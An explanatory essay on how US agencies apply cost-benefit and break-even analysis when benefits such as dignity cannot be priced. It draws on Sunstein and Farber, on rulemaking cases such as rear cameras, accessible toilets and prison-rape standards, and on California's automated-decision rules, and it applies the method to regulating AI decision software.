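# Cost-benefit analysis of AI rules when the harms cannot be quantified

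## What US agencies must do when a benefit cannot be put in money

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge whether a regulation's good effects justify its bad ones. The analyst lists the effects, compared with what would happen without the rule, and assigns them monetary values where possible. In the United States, the federal agencies that write rules also write the analyses. They have had to do so since the 1970s for certain rules with large economic effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2022).

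The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), decides which agency rules are significant and reviews them. For each significant rule, the agency must send OIRA the text, a statement of need and an assessment of costs and benefits. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, with one possible extension of 30 days, according to the Center for Effective Government.

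Rules on artificial intelligence can be hard to assess with cost-benefit analysis. A rule on driverless cars prevents crashes, which analysts know how to count and value in dollars. A rule on software that screens loan applicants might spare people humiliation or a loss of privacy, but many people doubt that money is the right measure of humiliation. A rule on the most capable AI models might lower the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody has reliable odds for it. Agencies can often quantify an effect, for example by counting the people wrongly refused a loan, even when they cannot monetise it, or put a money value on it.

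### How agencies price a risk of death

Agencies have a settled method for valuing deaths in money. It starts from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, uses the finding that people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If 100,000 people each face that risk, on average one of them will die of it. Together they would pay 100,000 × $90, or $9 million, to remove it, and that sum is the value of a statistical life.

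The value of a statistical life puts a price on small risks spread over many people, not on any one person's life. If an agency expects a rule to reduce the risk of death by one in a million for each of 50 million people, it counts 50 deaths prevented and, at $9 million each, enters $450 million as a benefit.

Even this number is less certain than it looks. Some of the evidence comes from the pay that workers receive for riskier jobs, and Sunstein concedes that this evidence is noisy because people choose jobs for many reasons and a car worker may not know how dangerous the plant is. For that reason, he treats quantifiability as a continuum. In 2010 the government put the social cost of carbon, its price for climate damage, at $23, but the range behind that figure ran from $6 to $66, and by 2013 the central value was about $36. An unpriced benefit is therefore an extreme case of a problem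 that appraisers already face.

### The two orders and the circular

President Clinton laid the foundation for the current requirements in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, the White House's *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993). Agencies must assess all the costs and benefits of a rule, including those that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". They may adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. Because the benefits need only justify the costs, an agency can adopt a rule whose priced benefits fall short of its priced costs if it can explain why the unpriced benefits make up the difference. Unless a statute requires otherwise, the agency should choose the alternative with the greatest net benefits, which under the order include distributive impacts and equity.

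In January 2011, President Obama reaffirmed these principles in Executive Order 13563, the White House's *Improving Regulation and Regulatory Review* (2011), and added the passage that matters most for harms to dignity. Under it, agencies must use the best available techniques to quantify benefits and costs "as accurately as possible". Where it is appropriate and the law allows it, they "may consider (and discuss qualitatively)" effects that they cannot readily put into numbers, but they do not have to. The order's examples are human dignity, fairness, equity and the way a rule spreads its gains and losses across the population. The 1993 order already mentioned equity and distributive impacts, but Sunstein points out that the words "human dignity" were new in this setting.

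An agency that leaves dignity out of its analysis of, say, a rule on facial recognition does not breach that sentence. But it could not declare that only effects valued in money count, because Executive Order 13563 also calls for a regulatory system that takes qualitative benefits and costs into account. Neither passage requires the agency to include dignity among them. The order creates no enforceable rights, so anyone who wanted to challenge the omission in court would have to rely on some other law. Courts have tended to push agencies toward quantification instead. Sunstein observes that they seem to demand a high degree of it from financial regulators.

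Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance to the analysts who carry out the orders. The 2003 version, which Sunstein quotes, says that the option with the largest monetised net benefit is not always the best one. Where unquantified effects are likely to be important, the analyst "should carry out" a threshold, or break-even, analysis to work out how large the unquantified benefits would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. The analyst should also say which unquantified effects matter most, and why.

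Twenty years later, OMB replaced that text with a new *Circular No. A-4* (2023), which said more about dignity. It advised agencies to ask the people a rule would affect how the rule might enhance or diminish their dignity or fair treatment. Its chapter on analytical approaches was milder than the old text on break-even analysis, stating that analysts "may also consider" doing one.

### What is in force in December 2026

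On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). The 2003 version has critics, including Cordes, who peer-reviewed the 2023 draft and wrote *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). The switch has mixed effects for benefits that cannot be put in money. The 2003 version lacks the advice to consult affected people about dignity, but its wording on break-even analysis is firmer.

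Executive Orders 12866 (1993) and 13563 both remain in force. Trump's 2025 orders on regulation treat the first as current law and do not change the second. An entry in OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* shows that OIRA was still logging new rules under the 1993 order in August 2026. In November, two tax-policy analysts, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, argued that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from OIRA's cost-benefit requirement. Speck (2026) excerpts their article in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

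Executive Order 14192 added requirements that apply regardless of a rule's benefits. An agency that proposes a new regulation must name at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new rule's costs with savings from old ones. Since fiscal year 2026, each agency has also had a cap on the costs it may add. A rule can therefore pass the 1993 cost-benefit test because of benefits that cannot be put in money, and still fail because the agency lacks offsetting savings.

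In EPA (2026), an economic analysis of emission limits for new gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency also announced that it would stop monetising the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, though it will still count tons of emissions. It argued that point estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially when analysts multiplied tons by a national average benefit per ton, which ignores where the pollution falls and who breathes it. The agency also said that health effects become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner.

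This practice made little difference to the turbine rule, which EPA expected to save operators a net $33.8 million to $87.0 million (at a 3 percent discount rate). It matters far more elsewhere, because EPA has said that these benefits made up most, if not all, of the monetised benefits of many air rules. An agency spokesperson told Axios that not monetising a health effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). But W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the pricing of health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" in an email to reporters, which Newsday printed.

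EPA is right that a single figure can hide a wide range, but the usual remedy is to publish the range. The turbine analysis instead gives costs to three significant figures and describes benefits in words. Its benefits chapter contains no break-even analysis. This matters for appraising AI rules because whether a benefit is "nonquantifiable" is partly the agency's own decision, which it can reverse.

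### Which AI rules the orders reach

The orders bind federal agencies, but not Congress, the states, other countries or companies that make voluntary commitments. They do not cover a California statute on AI, the European Union's AI Act or a laboratory's published safety policy, although anyone appraising such measures can use the same method. Executive Order 12866 also does not cover voluntary federal guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, because the order applies only to statements that an agency intends to have the force of law.

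The 1993 order left out independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (White House, 2025), changed the definition of "agency" to include them. The Federal Reserve is still exempt for monetary policy but not for bank supervision, so a Federal Reserve rule on banks' use of credit-scoring models would go to OIRA. Executive Order 13563 uses the 1993 order's definition of "agency", so its permission to consider dignity now seems to extend to the independent agencies too.

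A rule can require review even if its economic effect is small. As signed in 1993, Executive Order 12866 treats a rule as significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it raises "novel legal or policy issues", as many AI rules would. The order exempts rules about military or foreign affairs functions, except those on importing or exporting non-defense goods. Under that wording, a licensing rule for exports of commercial AI chips would need an analysis unless OIRA exempted it. The same rule might well be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement in Executive Order 14192, which does not apply to national security regulations.

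Sometimes Congress orders an agency to make a rule and leaves it no choice. Sunstein notes that the agency must still produce a cost-benefit analysis if the rule is economically significant, even though the analysis is essentially irrelevant to the decision.

### Three meanings of "cannot be quantified"

People who call a benefit nonquantifiable may mean quite different things, and Sunstein separates three of them.

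The most common reason a benefit cannot be put in money is missing knowledge. Officials may not know how many people a rule will help, or they may know the number but not what dollar value to give the benefit. For example, an agency might estimate how many prison rapes a rule will prevent but have no confidence in any dollar figure for them. The degree of missing knowledge varies. Under risk, the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, officials can name the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, which is often the case with terrorist attacks and financial crises. Under ignorance, which Sunstein thinks is rare, they can specify neither. EPA's argument against putting a dollar value on fine particles is also based on missing knowledge.

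Willingness to pay may also be the wrong measure, even when analysts know it accurately. Suppose people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year for independent access to public bathrooms. Sunstein doubts that this settles what the access is worth. It might improve their lives by far more than $200 suggests, since what people will pay depends partly on how much money they have. Congress also passed the Americans with Disabilities Act to secure equal opportunity, whether or not anyone was willing to pay for it. He accepts that the $200 might serve as a lower bound or a starting point.

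The last meaning is incommensurability, the claim that dignity and money cannot be measured on one scale and that trying to do so distorts both. Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind, and quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, overlooked honour and personal dignity. He still defends pricing on practical grounds, arguing that protecting the good through a rule will cost a specific amount whether or not officials name a price, and that it is better to know how much.

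An appraiser first has to settle why a benefit cannot be put in money, because each reason calls for different work. If knowledge is missing, the appraiser needs research or, failing that, ranges and break-even analysis. If willingness to pay is the wrong measure, a better survey only measures the wrong thing more precisely, and the appraiser needs other evidence about welfare or an argument about fair distribution. If the good is incommensurable with money, no study will change that, and the appraiser can only describe the good in its own terms and be open about what protecting it costs. An agency that wrongly treats a data gap as a matter of dignity skips research it could have done. An agency can also make the opposite mistake, treating an objection of principle as a data gap and paying for surveys whose results the objectors would never accept.

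Agencies have to sort the effects one by one, because a single rule can raise all three problems. For example, a rule might require lenders to explain the decisions of their scoring software. How many people the software wrongly refuses is a factual question that an audit could answer. The amount a poor applicant would pay for an explanation is a doubtful guide to its worth. Whether any sum of money could represent the insult of an unexplained refusal is a question about commensurability.

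### The rear-camera rule

In 2014 the Department of Transportation adopted a car-safety rule even though its monetised benefits fell short of its costs. The rule required rear-visibility technology, in practice cameras, in new cars and light trucks, to stop drivers from reversing over people. Sunstein reports costs of $546 million to $620 million, and perhaps as much as $924 million, against monetised benefits of $265 million to $396 million, with a high-end estimate of $595 million. He estimates that, on most reasonable assumptions, the shortfall was at least $200 million.

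The Department of Transportation could count the main physical effect, and its summary, *Rear-visibility systems are expected to prevent over one thousand backover injuries* (2014), gives that number as a yearly figure. To fill the gap in money, the Department pointed to values it had not priced. Many of the victims are very young children, for whom the standard $9 million might be too low. Some of the drivers are the children's parents, who live with the anguish for the rest of their lives. Disabled and elderly people are also at unusual risk and less able to protect themselves, which raises a question of fairness. A better rear view also makes a car easier to park.

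These benefits are hard to put in money for different reasons. The value of easier parking is simply unknown. Drivers would pay something for it, and a survey or the price of optional cameras could suggest how much. Fairness to disabled pedestrians concerns how benefits are distributed, and willingness to pay is a poor guide to that. The parents' anguish is harder to classify. One could read it as a real loss that the standard value omits and that research might estimate, or as a loss that no payment could match.

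NHTSA, the Department's road-safety agency, could not have dropped the project, because Congress had ordered a rule in the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007, as the agency acknowledges in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014). That may be why the Department could reason less rigorously. Sunstein notes that it ran no formal break-even analysis, and so did not test whether the unpriced values were large enough to justify the rule. Its main estimates imply that those values had to be worth at least $150 million if the lowest cost and highest benefit are right, or $355 million if the highest cost and lowest benefit are right.

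## How break-even analysis works and where it fails

A break-even analysis starts with the costs, which agencies can usually price more easily than the benefits. The analyst then considers whether the unpriced benefits are likely to be large enough to justify those costs. Businesses reason this way too. In an example from Sunstein, a property company does not know what rent its flats will fetch, but it knows that the investment pays at any rent above $800 a month and that less desirable flats nearby rent for $900. It can therefore go ahead without an exact forecast.

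Sunstein lists about two dozen examples from federal agencies between 2009 and 2013. In one, the Department of Homeland Security proposed controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The controls would cost about $95.5 million a year, and the Department estimated that the bombing cost about $1.35 billion. The rule would therefore break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years, but the calculation does not show whether it would.

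### Sunstein's procedure

Sunstein thought that agencies were using the method without explaining what made it work. His version can be set out as five steps:

1. Add up every cost and benefit that has a price. If the priced benefits already cover the priced costs, the rule passes.
2. State the shortfall, which is the amount the unpriced benefits have to make up.
3. Look for a lower or upper bound on those benefits. The rule passes if the lower bound exceeds the shortfall, and fails if the upper bound is below it.
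4. If there is no bound, compare the unpriced benefit with benefits that agencies have already priced. Sunstein's main yardstick is the value of a statistical life, about $9 million, which he suggests as a ceiling for harms short of death. EPA's price list offers smaller ones, such as $87,000 to $200,000 for a non-fatal heart attack and $430 for an emergency visit for asthma.
5. If no comparison helps, publish a conditional justification, stating what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost and what information is missing.

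Most of the analysis happens at the third step, where a bound on a quantity can be as useful as a bound on a price. If an agency knows that each unit of some benefit is worth $5,000, and can show that a rule will produce at least 10,000 units, it has a lower bound of $50 million even without knowing the exact number. Counts can help even without a price. A $200 million water rule that modestly improves 20 small lakes costs $10 million per lake, which is hard to defend. The same rule would cost $1,000 per body of water if it improved 200,000 of them, some of them large.

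A bound is only as reliable as the evidence for it. Sunstein suggests that the rear-camera rule could have closed most of its gap if easier driving and parking were worth at least $30 a car, or $180 million across 6 million cars. (The open draft of his article misprints the number of cars as 60,000.) He calls $30 a reasonable lower bound but gives no evidence for it, and he admits that many buyers seemed unwilling to pay about $45 for a camera.

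### When the steps run out

Break-even analysis does little to help an agency decide whether to act when the ranges of estimated costs and damage are very wide and the agency cannot narrow them. Sunstein imagines a financial rule that costs between $300 million and $5 billion and is meant to prevent a crash. Estimates of the damage from a crash run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. With the highest cost and the lowest damage, the rule has to cut the chance of a crash by 1 in 30 to break even. With the lowest cost and the highest damage, a cut of 1 in 170,000 is enough.

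Sunstein says that in such cases, which he hopes are very rare, regulators may have to "pick" or "opt". The first term comes from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People pick when they take an option without working out whether it is the best, because the calculation would be too much trouble. Opting is Ullmann-Margalit's word for making a decision so large that it transforms the values by which the person would judge it. Sunstein sees a parallel when a government makes a fundamental choice about its future while its basic values are at stake and it has no useful numbers.

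An agency that picks between adopting a rule and dropping it, with no reason to prefer either, may be breaking the law. American courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, and uncertainty alone is a poor excuse for making one. In a 2004 ruling quoted in the Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), a federal appeals court held that an agency must decide which competing estimate is most plausible and "hazard a guess as to which is correct". Sunstein accepts that picking would normally be unlawful, but he thinks there may be exceptions and cites the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's objections to the usual view.

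He also rejects a presumption against regulating whenever an agency cannot prove its case. He argues that this presumption is itself arbitrary if the benefits could be very large, and that people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds. In a companion comment on financial regulation, Sunstein suggests that agencies with too little information even for break-even analysis may have to use some version of maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while they look for better information.

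### Wheelchair-accessible toilets

In 2010 the Justice Department revised its building standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act. One requirement was more clear space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that a wheelchair user could move onto it from the side, often without another person's help. The priced costs were well above the priced benefits, which left out safety, independence and the avoidance of stigma and humiliation. In a calculation that Sunstein reprints, the Department used break-even analysis to find out how much these would have to be worth to cover the difference.

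For rooms with outward-opening doors, the shortfall was $454 million, or about $32.6 million a year over 54 years. The Department expected people with the relevant disabilities to use the newly accessible rooms 677 million times a year, so the shortfall was just under 5 cents a use. Inward-opening doors take up space inside the room, so the alterations cost more, and there are far fewer such rooms. The shortfall for these rooms was $19.14 million a year for 8.7 million uses, or about $2.20 a use.

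The Department was right to analyze the two kinds of door separately. Pooling them would have given a figure of about 7.5 cents per use and hidden the fact that one part of the requirement cost about 45 times as much per use as the other.

Sunstein finds the Department's conclusion reasonable but warns against dividing a cost into tiny units. Someone who uses a workplace toilet twice a day, 300 days a year, makes 600 visits. At $2 a visit that comes to $1,200 a year, which he calls "not exactly trivial". His other example is a rule that costs each American $3 a day. It sounds cheap, but it would cost roughly $350 billion a year. (The draft says "over $3 billion", which is too low by a factor of about 100.)

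The Department's own analysis illustrates the danger, because it expressed the shortfall for inward-opening doors in several ways:

| Unit | Amount needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Whole life of the rule | $266 million |
| Per year | $19.14 million |
| Per use of the toilet | $2.20 |
| Per visit to a building with such a toilet | 2 cents |
| Per American per year, over 15 years | 6 cents |

All five rows describe the same requirement, but a reader who sees only the 2 cents will probably approve it faster than one who sees the $266 million. Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the same point about wildlife in *Unquantified Benefits*, a 2022 post on the blog Legal Planet. People may balk at spending $5 million to save a thousand sea otters, but agree if asked whether each of ten million people would give fifty cents.

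Dividing the total cost by the number of uses is reasonable, since a cost per use can be compared with a value per use. But people have poor intuitions about very small sums, so an appraiser should also give the total and the yearly cost per person helped. For inward-opening doors, 8.7 million uses is equivalent to about 14,500 people making 600 visits each, at $1,320 a person. Readers can judge whether a year of private, safe access to a toilet is worth $1,320 more easily than whether one visit is worth 2 cents.

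Sunstein also objects to the per-American figure because the right measure is what the beneficiaries, and perhaps their friends and families, would pay. The Department did have a rough estimate of the value of avoiding stigma, based on transport, although Sunstein writes that it had no evidence. In one study, about 80 percent of disabled travellers used a separate dial-a-ride service when ordinary transit was available, and the Department supposed that the other 20 percent might have chosen ordinary transit partly to avoid stigma. From this it derived a 25 percent premium on the value of time saved. For avoiding stigma alone to close the gap, the premium would have had to be 140 percent for outward-opening doors and 4,690 percent for inward-opening ones. The estimate is crude, as the Department conceded, because those travellers may have had other motives. Still, it suggests that avoiding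 stigma could not by itself justify the inward-opening doors, and that the case for them depended on safety, independence and equal access.

### Standards against prison rape

Two years later, the Department of Justice issued national standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons, jails, juvenile facilities, police lockups and community confinement. Full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year. The Department estimated that more than 209,400 people were sexually abused in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008, and that ending the abuse there would be worth about $52 billion a year.

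The Department priced the most serious category of abuse in two ways. The first used a national survey that had asked people how much more tax they would pay to cut various crimes in their communities by 10 percent. Their answers implied a value of about $310,000 for each rape prevented. The second, the compensation method, added victims' medical and counselling costs to a sum for pain and suffering, drawn mainly from jury awards. It gave about $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile. The Department assigned lower values to less serious abuse. Under the compensation method, which it preferred, the average across all victims was about $248,000.

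By that method, the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1 percent of the total. The 1,671 includes victims of every kind of abuse, so multiplying it by $480,000 would overstate the benefit.

Sunstein, too, thinks compensation was probably the best measure available, although people's willingness to pay to avoid a risk is usually higher than legal awards. The survey concerned rape in general and asked what the public would pay to protect others, whereas the usual measure is what people would pay to protect themselves. He also doubts that anyone can sensibly say what "society" should pay to prevent one crime without considering everything else it could buy. Asking prisoners what they would pay to be safer would fail as well, because they have so little money.

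This dispute matters little for the decision. With the survey's lower values, the break-even point rises from 1,671 victims to 2,228, still only about 1 percent of the total. Break-even analysis is useful here because people can appraise the standards by judging whether they would reduce the number of victims by that many, without settling the price of a rape.

The Department did not estimate the standards' actual effect, and wrote only that it was reasonable to expect a reduction of at least this size. When a state juvenile justice agency objected that no data existed from which to predict the effect, the Department replied that this might be true, but that nobody had produced data showing its expectation was unreasonable, which shifted the burden of proof onto the critics. Sunstein's main criticism is that the Department should have explained why 1,671 was a plausible lower bound.

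The national total also hides large differences between types of facility. Prisons needed a reduction of only 0.32 percent to break even, but juvenile facilities needed 2.55 percent. Lockups accounted for $95.5 million of the yearly cost and needed 385 fewer victims to break even. The Department did not know how many people suffer abuse in lockups, so it could not tell whether 385 was a small fraction of them or most of them.

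### Farber's objections

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) grants that break-even analysis can be useful but doubts that agencies should rely on it so widely. He points out that Sunstein offers no evidence that it improves decisions. Sunstein cites no experiment comparing it with other ways of deciding, and no study of whether benefits later reached the break-even point.

Sunstein defends break-even analysis without claiming that it is accurate. He argues that when an agency publishes its assumptions, critics can challenge them and the agency can revisit them as evidence arrives. This works well for the prison standards, because the Department surveys prisoners about abuse and can compare later counts with the 1,671. It works less well for the toilets, because an agency can count how often people use them but can't measure whether a visit without humiliation was worth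 $2.20. People can only argue about that, although they can argue better when the figure is public.

Farber's sharpest criticism is of the comparison step, which he likens to comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange. Sunstein writes that it would be extravagant to value the dignity of wheelchair access above a human life. But the $9 million figure is a price for small risks of death, not a measure of the moral worth of a life. It should be compared with what wheelchair users would pay for small gains in mobility. If the purpose of the rule is fairness, the relevant value may be the one the whole population places on equal access, which could exceed $9 million. If 250 million adults each valued equal access at 10 cents, the total would be $25 million.

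Disclosure only partly meets this objection, because a published comparison lets a critic see the mismatch but does not supply the right figure. The comparison is safest when the same person faces both harms and both are measured the same way, as with a broken leg and a risk of death, but most harms to dignity do not meet these conditions.

Farber also objects to relying on officials to judge whether a benefit with no price is worth the shortfall. He sees no reason to trust an official's intuition about the value of a sea otter over a bus driver's or a schoolteacher's. Officials are less representative of the public and more exposed to lobbying. Even the published values can look strange when restated. By Farber's reckoning, the prison figures imply that a person would accept an extra 1-in-100 yearly chance of rape for about $4,000 more in pay.

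Farber's alternative is to survey the public. In a stated-preference survey, also called contingent valuation, researchers describe a policy and ask people whether they would pay a given amount for it. Such surveys can capture what people would pay for something that doesn't affect them, such as disability access they do not need. Sunstein has long distrusted these surveys because people tend to offer about the same sum whether an environmental problem is large or small. He suspects that they are paying for moral satisfaction. Defenders reply that careful design removes many of the faults. Farber's best argument is that an official who guesses at a value is answering the same survey question, but in a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

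That argument is persuasive where the missing value depends on public preference and there is time to survey people. It does not justify relying on a badly matched survey, as the prison case shows. Surveys also cost money, and Farber himself warned in 2022 that extra analysis delays rules and uses up staff time. By contrast, Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, another reply to Sunstein, welcomes break-even analysis as long as it does not draw effort away from measuring benefits.

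The statute itself is another source of public values. Congress wrote the Prison Rape Elimination Act to set a "zero-tolerance standard" and make prevention "a top priority", so Farber argues that the Department should have resolved its doubts in favour of protecting prisoners. But Congress also forbade standards that would impose "substantial additional costs" on prison authorities. The Department estimated that compliance would cost 0.6 percent of national spending on corrections, which it judged not to be substantial.

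The limit on costs mattered because stricter standards were available. A commission created by Congress had recommended a version that consultants expected to cost $6.5 billion initially and $5.3 billion a year afterwards. Some commenters urged the Department to go further because its proposal passed the break-even test so easily. The Department made many of the standards somewhat stricter, but declined to maximise net benefit. It could not compel state prisons to comply, and a state that refused risked losing only 5 percent of certain federal grants. The Department argued that states might ignore standards that were too costly, or pay for them by cutting other prison programmes.

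Farber calls these grounds dubious. A state that ignores the standards loses the benefit but also avoids the cost, and the Department had no evidence that states would make an all-or-nothing choice. In his view, break-even analysis made the refusal easier because it compared the rule only with having no rule, whereas the executive orders tell agencies to look for the alternative with the greatest net benefits.

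The Department's worry was reasonable in principle, since a strict standard that few states adopt could protect fewer people than a mild one that most adopt. But the break-even figure of 1,671 covers only one version, and comparing versions requires repeating the calculation for the difference between them. The commission's standards would have cost about $4.8 billion a year more than the Department's, excluding initial costs. At $248,000 a victim, the extra money would have been worth spending if it spared about 19,500 more people a year, or 9 percent of all victims. That target is much harder to meet than 1,671, so the calculation might have supported the Department's position.

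Sunstein mentions stricter and milder versions of the prison rule but sets them aside. He concedes that an agency with good bounds may still struggle to tell which version has the greatest net benefits. His defence of published assumptions does not solve this problem, because an agency that tests only one version never has to publish its assumptions about the others.

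## Appraising AI harms to dignity, privacy and fairness

Many companies use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. A regulator can estimate what it would cost them to test that software and hear appeals, but has no price for the experience of being refused by software without explanation. These harms are also harder to count than those in the prison case, where the Department of Justice had surveys of victims, because few people learn that software refused them wrongly. Much of the appraiser's work is therefore to find out how often it happens.

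### A worked example

Suppose a government requires companies that use AI software to approve or refuse applications to test it, explain refusals and let people appeal to a human. The rule and all its figures are hypothetical. Compliance costs $300 million a year and the software makes 30 million decisions a year, so the rule costs $10 a decision. If 1 percent of the decisions are wrongful refusals and the rule prevents half of those, it prevents 150,000 a year at a cost of $2,000 each.

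If the harm is a wrongful refusal, the relevant figure is the $2,000. Nearly all the other decisions would have come out the same way without the rule, and spreading the cost over them makes the rule look cheap, as 2 cents a visit did for the toilet alterations. The $10 figure applies if the harm is the insult of being judged by a machine without knowing it, because every applicant suffers that insult and a notice helps all 30 million. If the insult is being refused without reasons, and the software refuses 6 million people, the figure is $50 for each refusal explained. A rule may deliver all of these benefits, in which case they need to be worth $300 million together, not individually.

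Auditors need a definition of "wrongful refusal" that they can apply, such as a refusal the company would not have made if it had applied its own lawful criteria correctly. That definition misses people whom the software correctly refused but assessed in a degrading way, for example by reading emotions from their faces in a job interview. The appraiser should count people as well as decisions, because one applicant may get ten wrongful refusals from ten employers that license the same program. Assessing fairness also requires counts by race, sex, age and disability, since a rule could halve the errors and leave most of the remaining ones with one group.

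The next step is to separate the financial loss from the other harms. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $1,200 on average in lost pay, more expensive credit or a longer search. The rule then saves $180 million. To break even, its benefits to dignity, privacy and fairness must be worth the remaining $120 million, or $800 for each wrongful refusal prevented.

When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, another usually gets the post, so most of the wages go to someone else and are not lost to society. The appraiser should count only the net loss, such as a worse match for the employer. A wrongly refused loan, by contrast, may leave both the borrower and the lender worse off. If the net financial loss averages only $400, the amount left for dignity, privacy and fairness doubles to $1,600.

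American law offers some rough comparisons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer can claim $100 to $1,000, without proving a loss, from a company that wilfully breaks the rules on credit reports. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 caps damages for many claims of intentional job discrimination at $50,000 for small employers and $300,000 for the largest. Legislators chose these sums partly to deter deliberate misconduct, so they don't measure the humiliation caused by a software error. Still, they make $800 look reasonable and $20,000 much harder to defend.

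The break-even figure, before subtracting any financial loss, depends heavily on two facts about the software and the rule:

| Share of decisions that are wrongful | Rule prevents a quarter | Rule prevents half | Rule prevents three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $6,667 |
| 1% | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,333 |
| 3% | $1,333 | $667 | $444 |

An audit of a sample of decisions could establish which row applies, and a trial of the rule could help determine which column. An agency with a small research budget should probably fund these before a survey on the value of dignity.

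### What California priced

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules on automated decisions. Businesses would have to notify people before using automated tools for significant decisions about them, explain the result on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. The proposal also required cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments.

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the economists' appraisal of the package for the Agency, estimates the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $835 million. The economists assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time at $91.14 an hour. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply, so they averaged three scenarios in which a quarter, half or all of them did. The cost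 ranged from $358 million to $1.43 billion across the scenarios. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the estimates for the package covered only wages and contractors' fees and left out how businesses and consumers would react.

The economists found no data for putting a dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules. They described these benefits as less discrimination in hiring, more control over personal information and better health among people spared bias. The package as a whole still appeared well worthwhile, with quantified benefits averaging $18.6 billion a year against costs of $1.0 billion. Officials acknowledged in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) that the only benefit they had quantified was a reduction in cybercrime.

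The evidence for even that benefit is weak. Behnke and colleagues assumed that audits and risk assessments would cut losses from seven kinds of cybercrime by 12.6 percent. That figure came from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost more at organisations that complied poorly with security rules. They also projected that reported losses would grow from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036, or about 52 percent a year. Their formula divides total growth by the number of years, and they seem to have compounded the result, which exaggerates growth. For a loss that rises tenfold in seven years, the formula gives 129 percent a year, but the true compound rate is 39 percent.

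The automated-decision rules had a large cost and no priced benefit, which the cybercrime figure obscured. The assessment did not include a break-even analysis for them. Its estimates imply that they would cost roughly $250 million a year over ten years, without discounting. If preventing a wrongful decision is worth $2,000, the rules would have to prevent about 126,000 a year to break even. The economists counted businesses, working hours and California's 39 million residents, but not automated decisions, so readers cannot tell from the assessment whether that number is realistic.

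The missing benefits also distorted the comparison between versions of the rules. A stricter option raised the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules to between $1.8 billion and $2.9 billion, but the priced benefits of the package stayed the same, so a stricter rule could only look worse in money terms. The California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed the assessment and broadly accepted its method. It questioned the forecasts for tax revenue, investment and jobs, but did not raise the unpriced benefits.

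In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules on automated tools to cover only those that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. It dropped separate provisions on profiling for behavioural advertising, profiling at work and in education, and the training of automated tools. It also relaxed an exception that lets businesses refuse some opt-outs. Businesses using it no longer have to show that they evaluated the tool for discrimination, although the tool still must not discriminate unlawfully. The Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* repeatedly explains such changes as a way to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

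The changes to the whole package cut its ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). There was no comparable figure for the loss to the public. The privacy group EPIC (2025) argued that people rely too much on automated advice, so leaving out tools that assist a human decision-maker ignores a real danger. Much of the benefit the economists had described in 2024 also depended on businesses checking their tools for bias, which the Agency had made less necessary.

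The benefits described only in words had some influence. In 2024 the Agency rejected a milder option that left out behavioural advertising, partly because it would protect privacy less. A year later the Agency left out behavioural advertising after all and made several other cuts. The savings were the only part of the trade-off that anyone had measured, but they may not have been decisive, because the Agency was also responding to public comments.

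The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, put the narrower package's benefits at $282 billion over ten years, up from about $186 billion. The later figure includes $111 billion for 2037, a year outside the earlier forecast. The form also gives the milder alternative a cost of $7.8 billion, more than the $4.8 billion for the rules adopted, apparently because officials reused figures from the 2024 draft. They wrote that the unquantified benefits were "much more significant" than the costs, but offered no calculation to support this conclusion, which a break-even analysis should test.

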